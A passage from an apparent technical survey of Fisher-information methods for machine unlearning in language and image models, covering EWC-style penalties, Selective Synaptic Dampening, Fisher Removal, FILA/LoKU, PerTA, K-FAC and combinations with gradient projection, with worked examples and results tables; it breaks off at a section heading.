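*Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) computes Fisher scores on the forget set because it assumes no retain data is available. It then takes the inverse square root of the scores, which should restrain the parameters most sensitive to the forget data the least. The paper describes the opposite effect, with stronger restraint on more important parameters.

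The three-parameter example shows what the penalty does to a single step. The forget gradient is (3, −1, 3), the retain gradient is (0, 2, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. Let F equal the Hessian, with diagonal entries 10, 1 and 0.1. A plain gradient step minimises g_f·Δθ + |Δθ|²/(2η). Adding the penalty to this expression and setting its derivative to zero gives

Δθ_i = −g_f,i / (1/η + λF_i)

With λ = 1, the denominators are 20, 11 and 10.1, and the step is about (−0.15, 0.09, −0.30). The penalty halves the movement of the steep first parameter and barely affects the other two. The table compares this step with the plain and projected steps.

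| Step | Linear term | Curvature term | Rise in retain loss | Forget progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 1.90 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

When λ is 1, the penalty removes most of the curvature harm but only a tenth of the linear harm. At λ = 10, nearly all the remaining harm is linear. The penalty does not depend on the sign of the retain gradient, so it restrains a harmful movement and an equally large helpful one by the same amount.

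Part of the improvement comes from taking a shorter step. A plain step shortened until its forget progress is also 1.43 would raise the retain loss by 0.41, compared with 0.30 with the penalty and 0.29 for a projected step shortened in the same way. At equal forgetting, the penalty and projection are therefore about equally good in this example, although they remove different parts of the harm.

Training adds the penalty's gradient, λF_i(θ_i − θ_i⁰), to the forget gradient. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start, so the first update is the same as without the penalty. It grows as the parameters move away from their original values. This delay matters little when the learning rate is small and training takes many steps.

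The growing restraint can also give gradient ascent a stopping point that it otherwise lacks. If the forget gradient stayed constant, each parameter would settle where the penalty balances that gradient, at a distance of |g_f,i|/(λF_i) from its original value. In the example with λ = 1, the first parameter would stop after moving 0.3, but the third would move 30, far beyond the region where the expansion is reliable. A parameter with an F_i of zero would never stop. Errors in small Fisher scores are therefore more dangerous in unlearning than in continual learning, where the new task's loss usually has a minimum.

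### What the diagonal leaves out

The diagonal of F treats each parameter separately, although the effect of changing one often depends on how others change. Suppose two parameters each have a Fisher score of 1 and the off-diagonal entry linking them is 0.9. Under the full matrix, the penalty is 1.9 for moving both by +1, but only 0.1 for moving one by +1 and the other by −1. The diagonal penalty is 1 for both moves. It understates the harm of the first by almost half and overstates the harm of the second tenfold, even though the second would be an efficient way to forget.

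Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the approximation by adding noise to the parameters of a network that had learned the video game Breakout. The network tolerated noise better when it was concentrated on parameters with low Fisher scores than when it was uniform, so the scores contained useful information. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much damage as noise concentrated on the low-scoring parameters. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant. Such errors may do more damage in unlearning than under random noise, because the unlearning objective keeps pushing parameters in whichever directions promote forgetting.

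Low-rank adapters usually start training with one of their two thin matrices at zero, which makes the gradient for the other matrix zero as well. A penalty based on Fisher scores measured at this point would leave that other matrix unrestrained. *FIRM* (2026), an unlearning method for data held by several organisations, measures the scores at the pretrained parameters and expresses each adapter as the change it makes to the full weights. However, it uses the scores to merge separately trained updates rather than as a penalty.

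### Data labels instead of model samples

Many implementations replace the sampled outputs with the correct outputs from the data, which gives the empirical Fisher. Its diagonal is the average squared gradient of the ordinary loss over data examples. Kunstner and colleagues note that third-party versions of EWC have made this substitution. They show that the empirical Fisher need not resemble the curvature, even at a minimum of the loss. The empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher only if the model can represent the real distribution and has enough data to recover it. Large neural networks are unlikely to meet these conditions.

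The difference is greatest on text that the model has memorised. In the one-parameter model, the gradient of the loss on the correct token is −(1 − p), so the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². At p = 0.99 this is 0.0001, while the true Fisher is 0.0099, which is 99 times as large. The empirical score therefore protects retain text less when the model assigns that text a higher probability.

Even the true Fisher can understate the harm of a large change. Reducing the probability from 0.99 to 0.5 in this model raises the loss by 0.68. With λ = 1, the quadratic penalty for this change is 0.10 using the true Fisher and 0.001 using the empirical one. Both underestimate the rise because the loss is nearly flat around a confident prediction and becomes steeper as confidence falls.

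Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing a single output from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. For an LLM, this means sampling replacement tokens from the model's predictions on the retain text, then computing gradients as if those tokens were correct.

The empirical Fisher does contain some information that the average retain gradient lacks. Kunstner and colleagues show that it combines the square of the average gradient with the variance of the gradients across examples. For example, the retain gradients (4, 2, 0) and (−4, 2, 0) conflict in the first parameter, but their average is (0, 2, 0), which hides the conflict. Their empirical Fisher scores are (16, 4, 0), which reveal it. Each example's gradient must be squared before averaging, because averaging a batch first and then squaring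 gives (0, 4, 0), which hides the conflict too.

### Scores that go out of date

EWC measures F once, at the end of the old task, and keeps it fixed while the parameters move. In the one-parameter model, the true Fisher rises from 0.0099 to 0.25 as the probability of the correct token falls from 0.99 to 0.5. A penalty that used the original value would therefore be 25 times too weak when the probability reached 0.5. The empirical Fisher rises 2,500-fold over the same range.

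An unlearning method with a retain set could recompute the scores during training, as projection methods recompute the retain gradient. Each recomputation would require another pass over part of the retain set. The penalty would still need to measure distance from the original parameters, because if the reference point moved with the model, the damage done so far would go unpenalised.

### Selective Amnesia

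The best-documented use of the EWC penalty for unlearning is in image generators. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, start from the same Bayesian argument as EWC but reverse it. The original parameters reflect both the forget and the retain data, and removing the forget data's contribution leaves the posterior for the retain data alone:

log p(θ|D_r) = −log p(D_f|θ) + log p(θ|D_f, D_r) + constant

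The EWC approximation replaces the second term. Its Fisher scores come from images that the original model generates across all classes, including the one to be forgotten. This is consistent with the formula, because the first term subtracts the forget data's share of the curvature. But Heng and Soh found that directly minimising the likelihood of the forget class worked badly, so they trained the model to produce substitute images for that class, such as random noise. This change removes the subtraction, so the penalty partly protects the class the model is supposed to forget.

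The method also trains on generated images of the remaining classes, a technique called generative replay, which serves as a retain loss. In the main ablation, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had to forget aeroplanes. The table shows image quality on the other nine classes, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. The last column gives the average probability that a separate classifier assigned to "aeroplane" when the model was asked for one. Ideal forgetting would give about 0.1.

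| Setting | FID on other classes | Probability of aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.979 |
| λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.700 |
| λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.156 |
| λ = 50 | 8.41 | 0.142 |
| λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.235 |
| λ = 10, without replay | 126 | 0.737 |

Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 10 halved the FID, a clear improvement in retention. Forgetting also improved, which is surprising for a term that restrains change, and weakened again only at λ = 100. But the penalty could not replace training on retained classes (replay), without which image quality collapsed even at λ = 10.

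The ablation does not show whether Fisher weighting was responsible for the benefit. Heng and Soh did not report a run with λ = 0 or one with equal weights on all parameters, so keeping the model close to its starting point without Fisher weighting might have worked equally well. The penalty also did not prevent all collateral damage in tests on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, where forgetting one celebrity slightly changed the model's pictures of other celebrities with similar attributes.

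### Evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence for the EWC penalty in LLM unlearning. The closest published methods change the penalty or use Fisher information for something else. SUV, for instance, bases its penalty on the difference between Fisher scores on copyrighted and unrelated text.

*Second-Order Information Matters* (Gu, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the forget gradient by an approximate inverse of the empirical Fisher matrix from retain data. The penalty leads to a closely related step. If it replaces the usual term |Δθ|²/(2η) in the step calculation instead of adding to it, the best step is −F⁻¹g_f/λ. In the three-parameter example, with λ = 10 and F = H, this gives (−0.03, 0.1, −3), so the flat third parameter moves a hundred times as far as the steep first one. A small error in a low Fisher score could therefore have a large effect on the step.

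Comparisons of regularisers for LLM unlearning also tend to omit the Fisher penalty. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tests three ways of preserving retained ability alongside NPO. They are the ordinary loss on retain data, the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and a term that keeps the model's internal representations close to the original ones. The KL term was the strongest, judged by its effect on the retained-data gradients, and the paper suggests it as the default.

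This result is indirect evidence about the Fisher penalty, which approximates the same KL divergence. A KL term requires retain data throughout training, but it remains accurate as the parameters change and accounts for interactions between them. The Fisher penalty requires the data only once and then adds only a simple calculation for each parameter. It therefore makes most sense when the retain data will not be available later, as in continual learning. Most LLM unlearning experiments have a retain set throughout, which may explain why they rarely use the penalty.

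### K-FAC

Richer approximations keep some of the interactions between parameters that the diagonal omits. Gu and colleagues use small square blocks along the diagonal, each covering 48 parameters. This keeps the interactions within each block, but the blocks are too small to capture most of the interactions within a layer.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) uses the structure of a linear layer instead, where the gradient for one token is the product δxᵀ of output error and input. K-FAC assumes that the products of input entries are statistically independent of the products of error entries. The Fisher matrix for the layer then splits into two much smaller matrices, the average of xxᵀ and the average of δδᵀ, which can be called S_x and S_δ. The penalty on a weight change ΔW becomes

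(λ/2) trace(S_δ ΔW S_x ΔWᵀ)

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. Its full Fisher matrix would contain 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers, while K-FAC stores about 34 million, only twice as many as the diagonal.

K-FAC also connects the Fisher penalty with input projection. If S_δ were the identity matrix, the penalty would be λ/2 times the average squared change in the layer's output, |ΔW x|², over the retain inputs. KUDA builds its null space from the same matrix of inputs, but uses a threshold to allow or forbid each direction. K-FAC instead gives each direction a graded penalty, which S_δ increases for output changes that affect the model's predictions more. K-FAC still leaves out interactions between layers.

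### Curvature and memorised text

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) used K-FAC to study which abilities depend on high-curvature directions and which on low-curvature ones. Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorised example curves sharply. Merullo and colleagues argue that these sharp directions differ between examples, so averaging over a large dataset makes them look flat. For instance, a direction with curvature 100 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the others averages 0.01, while a direction with curvature 1 on every example averages 1.

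They estimated the K-FAC matrices for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens, sampling the labels from the model as the true Fisher requires. They then edited two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers, keeping the highest-curvature components that together held 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleting the rest. They did not train on a forget set, but they used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

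Before the K-FAC edit, the model could recite 99.9 per cent of the memorised test passages word for word. Afterwards it recited 3.4 per cent of passages from its training corpus and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of historical quotations. With BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, it recited 6.0 per cent of the corpus passages and 60.0 per cent of the quotations. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the K-FAC edit and to 23.6 with BalancedSubnet.

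The edit affected other abilities very unevenly. The table shows the share of the original score that remained on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent on the least common type, such as the names of companies' chief executives, but changed by only a few points on common facts such as each country's largest city. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the low-curvature directions behind arithmetic hold memorised sums or a precise general procedure.

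A Fisher penalty averaged over a broad retain set leaves these same low-curvature directions almost free to move. This should help when the forget set is memorised text, because unlearning can then change how the model stores the text without disturbing widely used abilities. But it also leaves arithmetic and rare facts that the model should keep with little protection, and a more accurate estimate of the average curvature would not fix this. The damage under a penalty could be smaller than in this experiment, because the edit deletes the low-curvature components, whereas unlearning changes them only as far as the forget objective pushes them. Adding more examples of a rare fact to the retain set would give that fact more weight in the average, but this works only for facts that someone has thought to include.

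## Using Fisher scores to select or scale parameter changes

A Fisher penalty uses only retain data, so it treats a parameter that stores forget content the same as one that matters to neither the forget set nor the retain set. Several methods instead compute diagonal Fisher scores on both the forget set (F_f) and the retain set (F_r). They then mainly change the parameters that matter much more for the forget set, without adding a penalty.

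### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed this idea for image classifiers. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) takes a trained model, its scores F_f and its scores F on the whole training set. Wherever F_f > αF, it multiplies the parameter by

β = min(λF / F_f, 1)

and it leaves all other parameters alone. The result is the unlearned model, with no further training. The setting α determines how specialised a parameter must be before it changes, and λ how much it shrinks. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a parameter with a forget score of 8 and an overall score of 0.5 has a ratio of 16, so it shrinks to a sixteenth of its value.

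Foster and colleagues chose this rule after rejecting two simpler ones. Setting every parameter with a non-zero forget score to zero would ruin the model, because most parameters have some effect on the forget data. Zeroing only those above a threshold treats a parameter just over the threshold the same as one far above it. Dampening reduces the jump at the threshold, but removes it only if λ is at least as large as α. With the settings above, a parameter with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses about 90 per cent of it.

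An operator who scores the whole training set once can discard the data afterwards. Foster and colleagues argue that F is nearly identical to F_r when the forget set is small, which is true of most parameters but not of the specialised ones that SSD targets. If the forget set makes up a tenth of the data, F is at least a tenth of F_f, so the ratio F_f/F cannot exceed 10 and a threshold of 10 selects no parameters.

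Foster and colleagues tested SSD on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which had to forget a class, a subclass or 100 random images. It ran 50 to 250 times faster than an earlier method that adds Fisher-scaled noise, and they found it competitive with methods that retrain on retained data. *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison to remove class labels from several related models at once.

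### Fisher Removal

Fisher Removal, Gu and colleagues' method for language models, scales a gradient step instead of the parameters. It adds γF_r⁻¹u to the parameters, where u is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, F_r⁻¹ is the approximate inverse of the retain Fisher matrix and γ is a step size. This step raises the forget loss.

The formula comes from Newton's method. At a minimum of the loss on all the training data, the gradients of the forget and retain losses are equal and opposite, so a step up the forget loss is also a step down the retain loss. If the retain loss is quadratic, multiplying the forget gradient by the inverse Hessian of the retain loss gives the step that takes the model straight to the minimum of that loss, where retraining would have ended.

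This reasoning justifies only one step. Near the new minimum, the retain loss can hardly fall further, and more steps that increase the forget loss also increase the retain loss. Gu and colleagues warn that utility might fall noticeably after a few iterations, though they report that the method forgets more reliably than gradient ascent and preserves more utility.

The method builds the inverse by starting from a constant c times the identity matrix and adding information from up to 1,024 retain gradients. The constant prevents division by zero, but it also limits the method's selectivity. If c is much larger than the squared retain gradients, the estimate is close to a multiple of the identity and the update is almost plain gradient ascent.

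Gu and colleagues also propose a gentler variant, Fisher Forgetting, which adds random noise that is larger where retain curvature is low. This noise can disturb memories stored in low-curvature directions, but it cannot target the ones to be deleted because the published update contains no forget gradient or forget Fisher score.

### FILA and LoKU

Fisher-weighted initialisation of low-rank adapters (FILA), from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, uses the ratio F_f/F_r to set the starting values of the adapter for each weight matrix W, which are usually random.

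1. Divide each weight's forget score by its retain score.
2. Add up the ratios in each row and take the square root, which gives one score per row.
3. Multiply each row of W by its score and use SVD to find the best approximation of the chosen rank.
4. Divide the rows by their scores again, which gives the adapter BA, and subtract BA from the frozen weights.

The model's output is still unchanged, but the adapter now contains the part of W most relevant to the forget data, as measured by the ratio. Training then changes only the adapter. The ratio affects the adapter's initial values but doesn't limit how training can change them.

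LoKU, the full method, combines FILA with a retain loss and a forget objective called the inverted hinge loss. This loss is 1 + p − q, where p is the probability of the true next token and q is the highest probability of any other token. It lies between 0 and 2, so it cannot decrease without limit as the loss used in gradient ascent can.

The main experiments removed 32 memorised passages from GPT-Neo models, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Training stopped once a model reproduced the passages no better than unseen text, or after 20 epochs (passes over the data). The table shows results for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Higher is better for reasoning accuracy and dialogue score, and lower for perplexity. Both objectives include a retain loss.

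| Objective and starting point | Epochs | Reasoning | Dialogue | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Gradient difference, random adapter | 14.0 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |
| Gradient difference, FILA | 6.8 | 44.8 | 9.3 | 68.7 |
| Inverted hinge, random adapter | 17.8 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| Inverted hinge, FILA (LoKU) | 10.3 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Inverted hinge, all parameters | 6.6 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |

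FILA reduced the number of epochs for both objectives on all three model sizes, but its effect on utility depended on the objective. With gradient difference on the 1.3-billion model, it raised perplexity from 31.8 to 54.5, probably because it also speeds up the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent. With the inverted hinge loss, it preserved or improved every measure in the table. Training all the parameters with that loss worked even better, so FILA only partly makes up for a weakness of the adapter.

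The results on TOFU were similar. LoKU largely kept the utility of Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B, while gradient difference lost much of it with or without FILA. However, LoKU overshot in some runs. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 10 per cent of the authors with adapters of rank 8 or 16, forget quality peaked and then fell. An operator without a reference model would not know when to stop.

These comparisons test FILA against random initialisation, so they do not separate the effect of the Fisher weighting from that of filling the adapter with large components of W. PiSSA, an earlier initialisation method, fills the adapter this way without using Fisher scores.

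### Task vectors and PerTA

A task vector is a model's parameters after fine-tuning on a task minus its parameters before. Adding the vector to another copy of the model tends to add the skill, and subtracting it tends to remove the skill. In unlearning, the task is learning the forget set. If θ₀ is a model that has not yet seen the forget or retain data, and θ_fgt is the same model after training on the forget set alone, the task vector is V = θ_fgt − θ₀. Subtracting V from the model trained on both the forget and retain sets should remove the forget content.

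Plain subtraction also damages retained knowledge, because V includes changes to parameters that both sets use. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each entry of V by a weight between 0 and 1 before subtracting it. In the Fisher version of their method, PerTA, the weight is

w = (g_f² + ε) / (g_f² + g_r² + 2ε)

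Here g_f and g_r are the parameter's entries in the average loss gradients on the forget and retain sets, and ε is a small constant. The sign of g_f does not matter because the formula squares it. Squared gradients of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set give a weight of about 0.8. A second version uses absolute values instead of squares, which keeps weights further from 0 and 1 and gives the same parameter a weight of about 0.67.

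PerTA's formula is only loosely a Fisher ratio, because it averages the gradients before squaring them, so opposing gradients from different examples cancel out. If a parameter has gradients of 4 and −4 on two retain examples and 1 on the forget set, PerTA gives it a weight of nearly 1 and subtracts almost all of its entry. Squaring first would give a weight of about 0.06.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is a perfect match with the reference model.

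| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget extraction strength | Retain extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −21.4 | 0.599 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |
| NPO with retain loss | −4.5 | 0.423 | 0.093 | 0.151 |
| Plain task vector | −12.5 | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Smallest half of entries removed | −8.8 | 0.483 | 0.049 | 0.136 |
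| Every entry halved | −2.8 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| PerTA, absolute gradients | −1.1 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| PerTA, Fisher | −1.7 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |

Both versions of PerTA improve greatly on the plain task vector, but they still lose more than half of the original retain extraction strength. Most of this loss does not show up in model utility. The Fisher version retains slightly more and forgets slightly less than the absolute-gradient version. The same trade-off appears in the averages over three forget-set sizes. On the 3B model, for example, the Fisher version has a retain extraction strength of 0.613 and a forget extraction strength of 0.092, compared with 0.563 and 0.082 for the absolute-gradient version.

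Raising the exponent further continues to improve retention and weaken forgetting. With eighth powers instead of squares, retain extraction strength on the 1B model rises to 0.493, but forget extraction strength rises to 0.138 and forget quality falls to −9.8. Squaring isn't special in these results, and the exponent is another setting to tune.

On MUSE's news articles, the plain task vector nearly destroyed the model's knowledge of the retain set, leaving a score of 0.023. PerTA raised this to 0.416 with absolute gradients and 0.464 with Fisher scores, compared with 0.560 for the retrained model. On the forget set, both versions of PerTA scored about 0.39, compared with the retrained model's 0.328, so they left slightly too much knowledge in place.

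PerTA is also fast. For the 10 per cent TOFU set, the Fisher version took 7.0 minutes, compared with 23.0 for NPO with a retain loss and 7.3 for gradient difference. Computing the weights from a fifth of the data cut the time to 5.2 minutes with similar results.

### Whether the Fisher score explains the gains

Much of PerTA's benefit seems to come from making a smaller change. In a control experiment, halving every entry of the task vector, without using importance scores, gave the same utility as the Fisher version and slightly higher retain extraction strength. The Fisher weights improved forgetting on all three forget-set sizes, but a constant slightly above one half might have achieved some of this too. Cai and colleagues report that a well-chosen constant works reasonably well but that results are sensitive to the choice, so PerTA's practical advantage may be that it needs less tuning.

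Sparsity explains little here. Removing the smallest half of the entries barely helped, presumably because the large entries cause most of the damage. Another control, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 1, is hard to interpret. Its forget extraction strength had a mean of 0.228 and a standard deviation of 0.256 across runs. Independent draws for a billion parameters should give almost the same result in every run, so this spread suggests that each run used one random constant for the whole vector. A better control would shuffle PerTA's weights among the parameters, which would keep their distribution but remove their connection with the data.

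Other methods update only selected parameters and freeze the rest. SalUn, a 2024 method for vision models, selects those with large forget gradients. It does not compare them with retain gradients, so it can select parameters that matter for both the forget and retain sets. Squaring the average gradient would select the same parameters, because it preserves the order of the absolute values. *SIMU* (2025), which proposes another selective method, notes that language tests of such methods mostly used models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and that the methods' value for text generators was largely unexplored.

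WAGLE selects weights by estimating their contribution to unlearning. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, compared it with FILA's relative Fisher score, random choice and other rules on a version of TOFU. Each rule selected the same number of columns from the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, about six million weights in total. They scored each rule by the gain in forgetting minus the damage to other abilities.

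The published margins imply that the relative Fisher score beat random choice by only 0.001 under NPO and 0.008 under SimNPO. WAGLE did worse than random choice by 0.13 and 0.29. Ranking whole columns may have disadvantaged WAGLE, since it scores individual weights. The Fisher result is more informative, because it shows that choosing weights by Fisher score instead of at random made almost no difference once the number of trainable weights was fixed. The comparison does not include training all the weights, so it cannot establish whether sparsity itself helped.

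The ranking of the selection rules also depends on the data and the forget objective. In a test using gradient difference on planted personal details, the relative Fisher score did only slightly better than WAGLE (102.96 compared with 101.39), and a different method ranked first when the test was repeated with new random seeds.

### Where the ratio misleads

A ratio does not show how important a parameter is in absolute terms. If the squared gradients are 100 on both sets, PerTA gives the parameter a weight of 0.5, the same as if both were 0.01. Subtracting half the task vector could do serious harm in the first case and almost none in the second. SSD leaves the parameter unchanged in both cases, which protects retained knowledge but also preserves any forget content stored there.

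Ratios are also unreliable when both scores are tiny, because a weight that hardly affects either set can still have a large ratio. In FILA, a weight with a forget score of 10⁻⁸ and a retain score of 10⁻¹⁴ has a ratio of a million. If the other 4,095 weights in its row have a ratio of 1, this weight makes the row's score about 16 times that of a row whose ratios are all 1. PerTA's constant ε limits the problem by pulling the scaling factors of such weights towards 0.5, but it also ignores real differences between scores smaller than ε.

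The model's confidence can also distort the ratio, because these methods use gradients on the correct text. In the one-parameter model, the empirical score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct token. If p is 0.99 on retain text and 0.9 on forget text, the forget score is 100 times the retain score, although the parameter controls both predictions to the same degree. The true Fisher scores differ by a factor of about 9.

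More fundamentally, content may depend on combinations of parameters. Suppose the forget answer depends on θ₁ − θ₂ and the retain answer on θ₁ + θ₂. Each parameter then has the same Fisher score on both sets, so SSD changes neither parameter and PerTA halves both entries of the task vector. But raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount would change the forget answer and leave the retain answer intact. Gradient projection produces this change because the forget gradient, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the retain gradient, (1, 1).

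### Evidence on localisation

Selecting individual parameters makes most sense if a model stores the forget content in particular places and a score can find them. *Storage Is Not Strategy* tested whether finding them is enough to decide where to intervene. Qian and colleagues planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in a low-rank adapter or in the main weights, and a score identified the location almost perfectly. They then compared unlearning each fact through the adapter with unlearning it through the main weights. Training the adapter worked better in 35 of 36 cases, so the location that held the fact was the better place to intervene in only 17.

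The result separates where knowledge sits from which update removes it best, two questions that selection methods tend to merge. But it compares one adapter with the main weights, and adapters may have been easier to train in this setting. It is weaker evidence about how to choose among individual weights within a layer.

Qian and colleagues propose ranking parameters by the predicted first-order effect of the actual update on forget and retain losses. Unlike a Fisher ratio, this score accounts for signs and the forget objective. The choice of objective strongly affects which weights are selected, and the sets for NPO and SimNPO had only about 14 per cent of their combined members in common. But even with a step that sometimes revises the selection during training, the new score beat random choice by less than 0.01 on the TOFU-based test.

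*SoK* (2025), a survey of LLM unlearning, describes another experiment in which updating randomly chosen regions worked as well as updating those that a localisation method had picked. Such results could mean that location does not matter, or that the methods failed to find the right location.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built a test that can distinguish these explanations. They trained OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group could update only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the weights trained on each set were known in advance.

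They then measured how well an unlearning method's changes identified the forget weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that choose where to edit, also scored near chance. None of the tested methods used Fisher scores, so FILA's ratio remains untested on this measure.

Boglioni and colleagues also applied ordinary gradient difference to only the true forget weights, freezing all others. The model forgot slightly more than with SimNPO, retained more of the retain set, and recovered fewer email addresses after further fine-tuning. Accurate localisation can therefore help a great deal, even with a crude forget objective.

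The planted knowledge makes this an unusually favourable case, because training kept the forget and retain details in separate weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that later unlearning could target those weights without using gradients to locate them.

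## Combining projection with Fisher regularisation

Gradient projection removes the linear term of the change in retain loss, and a Fisher penalty limits the curvature term, so combining them could limit both kinds of harm. The two techniques are also linked algebraically, because a penalty built from the full empirical Fisher matrix approaches subspace projection as its strength grows.

### Projection as an infinitely strong penalty

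For n retain examples with gradients g₁, …, g_n, the full empirical Fisher F is the average of g_i g_iᵀ. The penalty on an update Δθ is then

(λ/2) ΔθᵀFΔθ = (λ/2n) Σ (g_i·Δθ)²

Each term in the sum is the square of the first-order change in one example's loss. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when Δθ is orthogonal to every g_i, which is the condition subspace projection imposes.

Adding the penalty to g_f·Δθ + |Δθ|²/(2η) and minimising gives the step

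Δθ = −(I/η + λF)⁻¹ g_f

Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue μ, this step is the plain forget step multiplied by 1/(1 + ηλμ). The factor is 1 for every λ if μ is zero, and approaches zero as λ grows if μ is positive. In the limit, the step keeps only the part of g_f orthogonal to all the retain gradients.

The retain gradients (4, 2, 0) and (−4, 2, 0) give a diagonal F with entries 16, 4 and 0. For the forget gradient (3, −1, 3) and a learning rate of 0.1, the regularised step is about (−0.12, 0.07, −0.30) at λ = 1 and (−0.002, 0.002, −0.30) at λ = 100. Projecting out both retain gradients instead gives the step (0, 0, −0.30).

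Because the penalty squares each change in loss, it penalises decreases as much as increases. It therefore approaches unconditional projection as its weight grows. No quadratic penalty reproduces the conditional rule, which leaves helpful components of the update unchanged.

The diagonal approximation breaks the link between Fisher regularisation and projection. If the only retain gradient is (1, 1), every entry of the full Fisher matrix is 1, so raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount incurs no penalty. Keeping only the diagonal gives the identity matrix, which penalises any change. As λ grows, the full penalty leaves a forget gradient of (1, −1) unchanged, while the diagonal penalty shrinks the update towards zero. In the limit, the diagonal penalty freezes every parameter that has a non-zero gradient on any retain example, which in an LLM is nearly all of them.

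Even with the full matrix, the equivalence holds only for a single step. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) computes F once and penalises the total distance from the original parameters. An infinitely strong penalty would confine the model to a flat surface through its starting point, whereas projection with fresh gradients can follow the curved surface on which the retain losses stay constant. Ordinary training also cannot reach this limit by raising λ, because gradient descent on the penalty becomes unstable once ηλμ exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue μ. In the example, the threshold is λ = 1.25.

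### Both constraints in one step

To combine the techniques, minimise the same penalised expression but require that g_r·Δθ ≤ 0. Let D = (I/η + λF)⁻¹, where F can now be any approximation of the Fisher matrix. If the penalised step −Dg_f would raise the retain loss to first order, the solution is

Δθ = −D(g_f − c g_r), with c = (g_r·Dg_f)/(g_r·Dg_r)

In the three-parameter example, with a retain gradient of (0, 2, 0), λ = 1 and F equal to the Hessian, the step is about (−0.15, 0, −0.30). It achieves forget progress of 1.34 and raises the retain loss by 0.12. The table compares it with the other steps, each shortened to make the same forget progress.

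| Step | Linear term | Curvature term | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Penalty | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For the same amount of forgetting, combining the two techniques does about half as much harm as using either alone. The example is favourable because F matches the true curvature exactly and g_r lies along a single parameter. When g_r involves several parameters, the projection must account for the rescaling by D, and c does this in the same way as the correction for Adam.

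*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe et al., 2026) also argues that the projection must use the same geometry as the rescaling, citing the poor results of ONG. Its optimiser, FOPNG, keeps one Fisher matrix for old tasks (F_old) and one for the new task (F_new). It is designed to find an update v that satisfies g_iᵀF_old v = 0 for every stored gradient g_i, and it then subtracts v from the parameters.

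The published formula does not meet this condition in general. Its derivation compares the raw new gradient g with a vector rescaled by F_new⁻¹, so g_iᵀF_old v is proportional to g_iᵀF_old F_new⁻¹g − g_iᵀF_old g instead of being zero. Suppose F_old is the identity, F_new is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the stored gradient is (1, 1) and the new gradient is (0, 1). Rescaling without projection gives (0, 0.25), and subtracting this lowers the old loss. Subtracting the FOPNG direction, (−0.8, 0.05), raises it. Even a version that met the condition exactly would not guarantee first-order protection, which requires g_i·v = 0, without the Fisher matrix. Garg and colleagues nevertheless report strong results on small image benchmarks.

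### Why a long run may need both

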